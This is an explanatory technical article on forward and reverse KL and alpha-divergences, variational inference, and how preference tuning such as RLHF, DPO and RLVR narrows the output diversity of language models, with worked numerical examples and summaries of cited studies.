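# Mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences and the loss of output diversity in aligned language models

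## How language models are tuned, and what it means for their outputs to narrow

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as models that continue text. Developers then tune them to give answers that people like or that a program can check. Tuning makes the models more useful but less varied. When asked the same open question repeatedly, a tuned model gives answers that resemble one another more than the original model's answers do. A common explanation comes from statistics. Tuning fits one probability distribution to another, and a divergence measures how badly the fit misses. The divergence behind most tuning methods gives only a small penalty to a fit that leaves out some good answers.

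### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes the probability of a whole sequence as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model gives that answer with probability 0.36. Every possible response gets some probability, however tiny. To sample a response, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end.

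Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and only three continuations are possible: "river" with probability 0.7, "thief" with 0.2 and "weaver" with 0.1. The entropy is 1.16 bits. It would be 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options, if all three were equally likely, and zero if "river" had probability 1. Two raised to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, here about 2.2.

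Temperature is a setting that the model's operator can change at sampling time. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "river" rises to 0.91 and the entropy falls to 0.51 bits. At T = 2, the probability falls to 0.52 and the entropy rises to 1.47 bits. A high temperature makes a repetitive model's outputs more varied, but it raises the probability of bad tokens along with neglected good ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, asked the tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person, and it chose the first name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Adjusting the temperature did not solve the problem, because quality fell sharply.

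### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. When Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was tuned from that base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Much of the base model's variety is rambling of this kind.

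Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example responses to instructions, and this alone can narrow its outputs. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each training prompt has only one target response, a model that can represent any distribution minimises the loss by giving that response probability one.

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, and the later stages of training use this. Annotators mark the better response in each pair. A reward model learns to predict their choices and gives any response a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the ones that score well. The language model being trained is called the "policy", the reinforcement learning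 term for a rule that chooses actions, and is written π.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy optimised against it without limit can produce responses that score well but serve people badly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. A weight, β, sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reward, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a β of 0.05 with the SFT model as the reference. Dierking and colleagues instead write β for the inverse of this weight, so a large β in their experiments means a weak penalty.

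*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, including the weight β.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with such a program. *Tulu 3* also kept the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 models, whose weights and training data are public, went through RLVR without the penalty. Any explanation of narrowing that starts from the penalty must also account for models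 trained without it.

When ChatGPT first appeared, the standard recipe was SFT, then training a reward model, then RLHF. Lambert describes much longer recipes in 2026, with many rounds of training. One popular final step is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train several specialist models (nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3) and a single final model learns from all of them on text it generates itself. Most controlled studies of lost variety use simpler pipelines, so their results may only partly apply to the newest models.

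### Three things that "variety" can mean

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt after training. Many users call it mode collapse, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the phenomenon, lists symptoms such as prose that sounds alike, a tendency to rhyme in poems that should not rhyme, and an inability to produce random numbers. The essay also suggests that developers tolerate the collapse because tuning visibly improves the default answer, while the loss of variety is noticeable only when someone compares many answers.

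The definition concerns one prompt at a time, and Kirk and colleagues measured variety within a prompt separately from variety across prompts. To measure variety within a prompt, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scored the variety in each set of 16 and averaged the scores. To measure variety across prompts, they took one response per prompt and scored the whole pool. A model that gives the same sonnet to everyone who asks for one, but answers a request for a recipe with a sensible recipe, scores poorly only on the first measure. A model that opens every reply with the same compliment and bulleted list scores poorly on the second. Compared with SFT, RLHF reduced variety within a prompt substantially and variety across prompts to a lesser extent.

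Results also depend on how diversity is measured. Some measures count distinct runs of words. Others compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings, or check how often one response contradicts another. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, Karouzos and colleagues found that a tuned Olmo model's stories had more varied wording than the base model's but were more alike in meaning.

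Models from different companies can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around weaving. Over a set of open-ended prompts, the average embedding similarity between responses from different models was between 71% and 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

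Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, doubt that one general embedding score suits every task. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raised a related problem: two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas still passed the similarity threshold of 0.8, although the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed it two to three times as often. *Artificial Hivemind* also had no human baseline. In a fresh sample of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river, followed by a long tail of rarer images, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. So the concentration on a single image is real, at least for this topic, but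 nobody has shown how far it exceeds what a group of human writers would produce.

A theory of how a single model narrows does not explain why separate models settle on the same river metaphor, since each could have settled on a different one. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with text written by other models as possible causes of this agreement.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

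On tasks with right answers, variety is useful because repeated attempts help only if they differ. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied the measure to Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Putting an observed success rate into the simple formula gives a biased estimate, so they drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k samples picked from the 200 would include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n−c,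 k)/C(n, k). The best temperature depended on k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred, when the extra variety helped.

A narrower model can look better or worse depending on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Take a base model that solves each of 100 problems on 10% of its attempts, and a tuned model that always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model solves 50% of the problems and the base model solves 10% on average. With sixteen attempts, the base model solves about 81% on average, while the tuned model still solves 50%.

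*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported a loss of this kind after RLVR. On some problems, the base model could still reach a correct line of reasoning and the trained model could not. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this reversal "pass@k inversion" and locates it in problems that the base model rarely solves. On 1,060 new competition problems, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) confirmed the inversion for two models with 1.5 billion parameters but found none for two with 7 billion. Training locked a minority of solvable problems into wrong answers but improved performance several-fold on others that had been equally hard for the base model, so an inversion does not mean that training hurt performance on hard problems in general.

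### When narrowing is welcome and when it is costly

Some of the variety a model loses in tuning consists of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model is right on 56% of single attempts and the version tuned for reasoning on 93%, yet every version finds a right answer within sixteen attempts on 94% to 97% of the problems. Tuning made the model more reliable on these problems without reducing the number it can solve. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all responses with the variety among correct ones only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 38% of the lost variety on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions with checkable constraints.

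Whether a loss of diversity is welcome depends on the request, as Jain and colleagues argue. A model should always give the one right answer to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", but its answers to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can vary. If asked for the number of divisors of 196, it should always give the correct number, and only its method should vary. A model that always rolls a four when asked to roll an imaginary die gives an acceptable answer to each person who asks once, but its answers across many requests don't match the rolls of a fair die.

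The same is partly true of fiction. A judge model preferred the fully tuned Olmo models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but Karouzos and colleagues describe the result as better stories "at the cost of formulaic variation". This helps someone who wants one story, but may not help someone who wants twenty, or a developer who uses the stories to train another model. Lanchantin and colleagues raise the risk that training on repetitive synthetic data can make the new model's outputs narrow too.

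Contested questions are harder, because the answers that disappear may be the considered views of many people. Dierking and colleagues point out that tuning is meant to make some responses more likely and others rare, and that it can also make legitimate alternatives rare. A one-sided default need not do much harm if the model can still depart from it. An assistant may suggest a meat dish to a stranger, for example, provided that it changes the suggestion on learning that the stranger is vegan. To test whether that flexibility survives, the researchers tuned models towards one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon took the favoured side by default. With more training they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to, mostly because they could no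 longer identify which answer matched that side. The training was deliberately lopsided, whereas commercial models learn from a mixture of aims, so the experiment shows what such pressure can do but not how much of it deployed models have undergone.

The remedy for these losses depends on their source, so it matters how much of the narrowing comes from the choice of divergence. If the divergence in the training objective is the cause, developers can replace it. If the reward itself favors only a handful of answers, or if the examples and the base model were already narrow, a different divergence may change very little.

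## Forward KL, reverse KL and the alpha-divergences between them

The value of the Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on which of the two distributions comes first, so there are two ways to score the same fit. Let p be the target distribution and q the distribution that someone fits to it. When the fit is a language model, q is the policy π. The two scores are:

- Forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]
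- Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

The sums run over all outcomes x and become integrals when x is continuous. Logarithms from here on are natural. Both scores are positive unless q equals p.

### Missing mass and misplaced mass

Both formulas average a log ratio of the two distributions, but forward KL weights the average by the target and reverse KL weights it by the fit, so they penalize different errors. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.5 under the target but only 0.001 under the fit. It adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1, to the forward KL and 0.001 × log 0.002, or about −0.006, to the reverse KL. If the target's probability is 0.001 and the fit's is 0.5, the two contributions swap. Forward KL is therefore high when the fit misses mass that the target has, and reverse KL is high when the fit puts mass where the target has almost none.

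Forward KL is infinite if the fit q has q(x) = 0 at any point where the target p has some probability. A fit with finite forward KL must therefore give some probability to everything the target can produce, which is why forward KL is called "zero-avoiding". Reverse KL is infinite if q gives some probability to a point where p(x) = 0. It is called "zero-forcing" because a fit with finite reverse KL must be zero wherever the target is zero.

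The reverse KL penalizes leaving outcomes out, even though an outcome's term is slightly negative when q gives it less probability than p does. Because q must sum to one, the missing probability goes to other outcomes, where q exceeds p and the log ratio is positive. Suppose that q is proportional to p on a region holding a share m of the target's mass and is zero everywhere else. Inside the region, q is 1/m times p, so the reverse KL is −log m. This is 0.11 when q leaves out a tenth of the target's mass, 0.69 when it leaves out half, and 4.6 when it leaves out 99%. The forward KL is infinite in all three cases.

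*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves this formula for a fit that copies one component of a mixture whose components do not overlap. Its claim that reverse KL "never penalizes the absence of uncovered modes" is too strong, since −log m is a penalty for this absence. The penalty is mild, and a fit may incur it to avoid a larger one, but when nothing else constrains the fit, it is enough to rule out dropping any part of the target.

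### Origins in approximate inference

Researchers used both directions of the KL divergence for approximate inference long before language models were tuned as chatbots. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst has data x and unknown quantities z, and wants the posterior distribution p(z|x), which equals p(z,x)/p(x). The numerator is usually easy to evaluate for any given z, but the denominator, called the evidence, is a sum over every possible z. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n data points into K clusters, where the sum has Kⁿ terms, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for three clusters and a hundred points.

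Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The analyst chooses a family of manageable distributions, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member with the lowest reverse KL to the posterior. Writing out the posterior inside the logarithm gives

KL(q||p(z|x)) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z,x)] + log p(x),

where E_q is an average over samples from q. The evidence now stands alone in the last term, which does not depend on q, so the search can ignore it. The first two terms need only samples from q, which the analyst has chosen to be easy to sample, and values of p(z,x), which are easy to calculate. With the sign reversed, these two terms form the "evidence lower bound", the quantity that variational methods maximise. Forward KL offers no such shortcut, because its average runs over samples from the posterior, and the posterior is the distribution that the analyst could not handle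 in the first place.

Variational inference uses reverse KL mainly for convenience. Some researchers justify reverse KL by the lower bound it gives on the evidence, but Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, shows that other divergences also give bounds, and argues that only the computational properties of reverse KL set it apart. As Blei and colleagues note, variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior, a drawback that was familiar to statisticians.

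Forward KL is easy to minimise when samples from the target are available, even without a formula for it, whereas reverse KL is easy to minimise when the target can only be evaluated up to a constant. In pretraining, the target is the distribution that produced the text, and the corpus is a large sample from it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that minimising the forward KL from the corpus to the model is exactly maximum likelihood, the usual next-token training.

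Expectation propagation gets some of the benefit of forward KL without samples from the target. Minka's 2001 paper, *Expectation Propagation for approximate Bayesian inference*, developed it from an older method that passed through the data only once. A posterior is a product of factors, typically one for the prior and one for each observation, and the algorithm keeps a simple approximation of each factor. As *Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (2015) describes the loop, the algorithm replaces one of these approximations in the current fit with the exact factor. It then finds the simple distribution with the lowest forward KL from the result, and divides out the other approximations to get a new one for that factor. If the simple distributions are Gaussians, the fitting step requires only a mean and a variance. The algorithm cycles through the factors until the approximations stop changing.

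At each step, however, the algorithm relies on its own approximations of all the other factors, so a low forward KL at every step does not guarantee the lowest forward KL overall. Minka shows that reverse KL is the only member of the alpha family for which the piecewise problem and the whole problem have the same solutions.

The names "forward" and "reverse" are not used consistently. *Expectation Propagation* (2014), a set of notes on the method, calls KL(p||q) the reverse direction. Whether a KL term is mode-seeking or mass-covering also depends on which of its two arguments is being trained. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) trains two distributions towards each other with a KL term in each direction, and both terms are mass-covering because each one trains its second argument.

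### A single Gaussian fitted to two peaks

Suppose we fit a single Gaussian to a target that is an equal mixture of N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1), where N(m, v) is the Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The target has two peaks with almost no probability between them.

For forward KL, the only part of the formula that depends on the fit is the average of −log q(x) over the target, which for a Gaussian is

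½ log(2πv) + E_p[(x − m)²] / (2v).

Forward KL is lowest when m is the target's mean and v is its variance. The mean is 0. The variance is 17, because each peak has a variance of 1 and its centre lies 4 from the mean, which adds 4² = 16. The best fit under forward KL is therefore N(0, 17), a wide hump that is highest at 0, where the target is nearly empty. It puts 19% of its mass between −1 and 1, where the target has about 0.1%.

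N(4, 1) matches the right-hand peak, which holds half of the target's mass, and leaves out the left, so its reverse KL is −log ½, or 0.69. The Gaussian that minimises reverse KL is almost identical to this one. The wide hump has a much higher reverse KL because many of its samples land in the gap between the peaks, where the target's density is tiny. Narrowing the hump helps a little, but even the best Gaussian centred on zero, with a variance of about 12, has a reverse KL of 1.87.

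| Fit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, N(0, 17) | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| One peak, N(4, 1) | 15.3 | 0.69 |

The 15.3 comes from the half of the target that the one-peak fit misses. A Gaussian is never exactly zero, but the density of N(4, 1) around −4 is so small that the log ratio there averages about 31.

N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1) have the same reverse KL, so which peak the search ends on depends only on where it starts. When the peaks have unequal weights, copying the heavier one gives the lower reverse KL. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.36 for the heavier peak and 1.20 for the lighter one. Minka stresses that the mass of a peak matters here and not its height, so fitting a low, broad peak can give a lower reverse KL than fitting a tall, thin one. *CoDMD* shows that if no member of the family can copy a peak exactly, the misfit within the peak adds to −log m, so a lighter peak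 can have the lower total if the family fits its shape more closely.

The peaks must also be far enough apart for reverse KL to favour a single one. When two peaks overlap heavily, one Gaussian can cover both without putting much mass where the target is low, so reverse KL favours covering both. But the fit can still be too narrow. In Minka's example, a hundred identical Gaussians in a row overlap to form a plateau, and the Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL is only as wide as one of them.

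### The same target without the restriction

A crude version of the two-peak target has only three outcomes, left, middle and right, with probabilities 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. The fit can now be any categorical distribution over these outcomes, meaning any three probabilities that sum to one.

| Fit (left, middle, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.36 | 0.91 |
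| One peak (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| The target (0.495, 0.01, 0.495) | 0 | 0 |

The target itself is now a candidate, and it has a lower divergence than both the even spread and the single peak in either direction. If those two were the only candidates, the two directions would still rank them differently. Minimising forward KL subject to the probabilities summing to one requires p(x)/q(x) to be the same for every x, and minimising reverse KL under the same constraint requires log [q(x)/p(x)] to be the same for every x. Since both distributions sum to one, each condition gives q = p.

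So "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe the best imperfect fit, and they apply only when the family contains no perfect one. Minka concludes that if the family fits the target well, every divergence gives a similar result and only the amount of computation matters.

Forward and reverse KL can produce these different errors even when the outcomes are discrete, if the fit must assume independence. In another of Minka's examples, two binary variables are both 0 with probability ¼ and both 1 with probability ¾, so they always agree. The fit must treat them as independent. The best fit under forward KL gets each variable's own probabilities right, but gives 3/8 of its mass to pairs that disagree, which never occur. The best fit under reverse KL puts all its mass on (1, 1) and none on (0, 0).

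Using a larger family reduces this problem. A mixture of two Gaussians can match the two-peak target exactly, which takes the lowest possible reverse KL from 0.69 to zero. More generally, *Variational Inference with Mixtures of Isotropic Gaussians* (2025) proves that with N equally weighted components, the lowest reverse KL falls at least as fast as a constant times (log N + 1)/N, provided that the target is itself a mixture of such Gaussians. However, *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (2026) shows that when each component treats the variables as independent, going from one component to K lowers the lowest reverse KL by at most log K. A target with strong dependence among many variables can therefore need an enormous number of components to fit closely.

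Language models are, strictly speaking, a restricted family. Aboulalaâ notes that the true distribution of language generally lies outside the set a transformer can represent, though this does not establish how poorly a large model approximates any particular target.

A model that fits its target perfectly is also only as varied as that target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this for mixtures of Gaussians. If the training data come from only some of the peaks, the fit with the lowest forward KL gives the other peaks no weight. Forward KL covers only what the data contain, so it does not prevent a loss of diversity in a model trained on one example response per prompt.

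There is one further complication, because an optimum is useful only if training reaches it. Software usually stores a categorical distribution as one unbounded score per outcome, which it exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. For outcome i, the slope of forward KL with respect to the score is q(i) − p(i). The slope of reverse KL is

q(i) × (log [q(i)/p(i)] − KL(q||p)).

The factor q(i) makes the reverse KL slope tiny for any outcome to which the fit gives very little probability. In the one-peak fit in the table, the right-hand outcome has a slope of about −0.49 under forward KL and −0.05 under reverse KL. If the fit gave that outcome a probability of 0.0001 instead, the forward slope would hardly change, but the reverse slope would be about −0.001. In a training run that uses only the fit's own samples, the outcome would also appear only about once in ten thousand draws. A fit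 can therefore stay near one peak for a long time even though its objective favours covering both.

*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies the same problem when the target and the fit are both mixtures of two Gaussians. Gradient descent on reverse KL can lose a peak even though the fit has a component for each, so a family rich enough to keep every peak at the optimum does not guarantee that training will keep them all. Annealing mitigates this by first raising the target to a power below one, which flattens it as a high temperature does, and then gradually restoring it.

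### The f-divergences and the alpha family

Forward and reverse KL belong to a wider class. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0, and define

D_f(p||q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)).

This is an f-divergence. It is never negative, and if f is strictly convex at 1, it is zero only when q equals p. The result for the unrestricted categorical distribution therefore holds for all such divergences, which have the same optimum when the fit can take any shape.

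Setting f(t) = t log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = −log t gives reverse KL. An f-divergence is zero-forcing if f(t) goes to infinity as t approaches 0, because placing any mass where the target has none then makes the divergence infinite. It is zero-avoiding if f(t)/t grows without limit as t increases, because assigning zero probability to anything the target can produce then makes the divergence infinite. Total variation distance, which uses f(t) = ½|t − 1| and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, has neither property.

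The alpha-divergences form a path through this class, with one parameter:

D_α = [1 − Σ p(x)^(1−α) q(x)^α] / [α(1 − α)].

The formula is 0/0 at α = 0 and α = 1, so its values there are defined as limits. Near α = 1, the term p^(1−α) q^α equals q × (p/q)^(1−α), which is approximately q × [1 + (1 − α) log(p/q)]. Summing over outcomes gives 1 − (1 − α) KL(q||p), so the whole expression tends to KL(q||p), the reverse KL. The same steps with p and q exchanged show that it tends to the forward KL as α approaches 0. At α = ½, the formula is symmetric in p and q and becomes 2 Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))². This is four times the squared Hellinger distance, when the squared distance is defined with the usual factor of ½.

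Minka uses the opposite numbering, with forward KL at 1 and reverse KL at 0, so the value used here is 1 minus Minka's.

| α here | Minka's α | Treatment of zeros | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 1 or above | Avoids zeros where the target has mass | Forward KL at 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Neither | Squared Hellinger at ½ |
| 1 or above | 0 or below | Forces zeros where the target has none | Reverse KL at 1 |

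For α between 0 and 1, the divergence stays finite even when the two distributions do not overlap. Its maximum is 1/[α(1 − α)], which is 4 at α = ½. Missing a peak is therefore penalized, but only by a finite amount. Minka describes the resulting fits as representing several peaks while ignoring any that lie far from the main mass, with α determining how far away a peak must be to be ignored.

In the earlier example with peaks at −4 and 4, the divergence at α = ½ is 0.94 for the wide fit and 1.17 for the one-peak fit, so the wide fit is still better. The best Gaussian switches from the wide fit to the one-peak fit at an α of about 0.6. In Minka's example, which has a tall, narrow peak beside a short, wide one, the fit changes gradually with α, and the largest changes come around ½. If the family contains only single-peaked shapes, an intermediate α changes which of them fits best, and by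 how much, but the fit still has one peak.

The best compromise depends on how the fit will be used. Minka generated many random mixtures of two Gaussians, fitted one Gaussian to each, and compared how much mass the target and the fit placed above zero. This comparison stood in for a classification task. Forward KL gave the smallest average error, while the reverse-KL fits tended to put all their mass on one side.

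For learning mixture models, however, Minka recommends the opposite choice. The posterior has several identical peaks because swapping the labels of two clusters does not change the model. Fitting one peak therefore loses nothing, while covering them all wastes effort on duplicates. In text, dropping one of two wordings of the same answer likewise does little harm, but dropping one of two different answers may matter a great deal. Divergences of this kind do not distinguish these cases because they depend only on probabilities.

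### Rényi's version and the noise at the mass-covering end

Alpha-divergences other than reverse KL remained awkward to use on large problems. Expectation propagation had an extension, which Minka, in *Power EP*, created by minimising an alpha-divergence at each step in place of KL. Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, instead gave the whole family an objective much like the evidence lower bound. They started from the closely related divergence of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

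[1/(α − 1)] log Σ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α).

The sum is the same one that appears in the alpha-divergence. For any fixed α between 0 and 1, the two formulas therefore rank all fits in the same order and have the same best fit. The logarithm is what makes Rényi's version useful, because it turns the unknown evidence into a separate constant, which drops out as it does in ordinary variational inference. What remains to maximise is

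[1/(1 − α)] log E_q[(p(z,x)/q(z))^(1−α)].

This needs only samples from q and values of p(z,x). As α approaches 1, it becomes the ordinary evidence lower bound, and smaller values of α give fits that cover more mass. Li and Turner's α thus runs in the same direction as the α used here.

At α = 0, however, Rényi's divergence is zero for every fit that gives some probability to everything in the target, so it does not equal forward KL. This is because for α close to 0 it is roughly α times the forward KL. Li and Turner list the limit as a check on which outcomes have any probability at all, rather than as a divergence. The best fit still approaches the forward-KL fit as α falls towards 0, but at exactly 0 every Gaussian fits equally well.

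Li and Turner also worked out a case with a single peak, in which two independent Gaussian variables are fitted to a correlated pair. The fitted means are correct for every α, but the fitted variances depend on α. If each target variable has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their formula gives a fitted variance of 0.19 at α = 1 (reverse KL), 0.44 at α = ½, and the correct value of 1 as α approaches 0. Reverse KL can therefore lose most of the target's variance even when the target has only one peak.

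In their experiments with small neural networks on regression problems, mode-seeking settings tended to give more accurate predictions, and mass-covering settings gave better estimates of uncertainty. Setting alpha to ½ did well on both overall, although the best value varied by dataset.

Mass-covering objectives have a practical weakness when the samples come from the fit q, because few samples land in regions that q neglects. The gradient of the Rényi objective is a weighted average over samples, with weights proportional to (p/q)^(1−α). The weights are equal at α = 1, and as α falls, the rare samples that land where q is much too small get more weight. When Li and Turner trained a model of face images with 50 samples per step, the largest weight typically made up more than 75% of the total, so most of the update came from one sample.

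Using few samples also biases the method towards reverse KL. With one sample per step, the estimated objective is the ordinary evidence lower bound for any α. Li and Turner therefore suspect that the effective α is closer to 1 than the value the user set, and suggest choosing a lower α to compensate.

In *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, Geffner and Domke (2020) asked whether methods without this bias do better. They measured the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the sampled gradients. When both distributions treat their variables as independent, the ratio for reverse KL does not depend on the number of variables. For any other α, each additional variable multiplies the ratio by a factor below one, unless the fit is already correct for that variable. If every factor were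 0.9, the ratio for 128 variables would be about 1.5 millionths of the ratio for one.

Geffner and Domke's experiment used a very easy problem. The target was a standard Gaussian, and the fit was a Gaussian with the right mean, independent variables and standard deviations that started at 2 instead of 1. The family of fits contained the target, so every divergence had the same optimum. Reverse KL reached it in about 30 steps, regardless of the number of variables. With 128 variables, the other α values (0.6, 0.1 and −0.5 in the numbering used here) made no real progress in 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 samples per step. They add that biased methods on problems with many variables often end up minimising reverse KL, whatever α the user chose.

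Intermediate values of α can be a reasonable compromise. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) compared errors in estimated gradients for a Rényi-type objective, where a lower α reduces bias and a higher α reduces noise. With 512 samples and a fit close to the target, the best α rose from 0.3 in 100 dimensions to 0.8 in 1,000, which is closer to reverse KL.

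Forward KL can still be minimised effectively when samples from the target are available, as the success of pretraining shows. The noise arises when a method draws samples from the fit and reweights them to imitate the target. A response of several hundred tokens poses the same difficulty, because its ratio p/q is the product of several hundred per-token ratios. Replacing reverse KL with a more mass-covering divergence may therefore give less coverage than the formula implies if the language model is still trained on its own samples.

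## What preference tuning optimises

RLHF rewards good responses and penalises the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. Maximising this objective is equivalent to minimising a single KL divergence, from the policy to a target distribution. The claim that tuning is mode-seeking refers to this second divergence, although many accounts apply it to the penalty.

### From a reward to a target distribution

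Fix a prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for a response y. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π||π_ref).

Now define a target distribution

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rest takes three steps.

1. Take logarithms in the definition of p and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log [p(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.
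2. Put this into J and write the penalty as an average: J(π) = E_π[β log (p/π_ref) − β log (π/π_ref)] + β log Z.
3. The reference model cancels inside the average, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||p).

Z does not depend on the policy. The policy with the highest J is therefore the one with the lowest reverse KL to p.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proved that, within any family of policies, the policy that maximises J is also the one that minimises KL(π||p), and that over all distributions the optimum is p itself. An early RLHF paper from 2019 had stated the optimum without deriving it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, traces the result to older work on control as inference, and calls it mathematically the same as the argument behind variational inference.

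Suppose the reference model completes "Time is a" with "river" (0.7), "thief" (0.2) or "weaver" (0.1), and the reward is 1 for "thief" and 0 for the others. At β = 1 the target probabilities are 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07. At β = 0.5 they are 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. "River" remains seven times as likely as "weaver" at every β because the two have the same reward. In general, the ratio of two responses' target probabilities is their ratio in the reference model multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first response's reward minus the second's.

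Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same identity using the evidence lower bound. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and p is the posterior. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, then p is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

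The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target from approximating it, and either step can go wrong independently of the other. The choice of target is also limited. Korbak and colleagues point out in the distribution-matching paper that a reward scores one response at a time, so it cannot encode a requirement such as "half of the outputs should mention women". Any variety in the target p must come from the reference model, and it remains only where differences in reward are small relative to β.

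### The penalty is not the fit

J contains KL(π||π_ref), while the rewritten objective contains KL(π||p). Both are reverse KLs, so they are easy to confuse. The penalty in J, KL(π||π_ref), contains no reward term. On its own, it is lowest when the policy equals the reference model and so keeps all of that model's variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, confuses them when it notes that DPO uses reverse KL to tie the policy to the reference model and explains that reverse KL "prefers to concentrate probability mass on a few high-reward responses".

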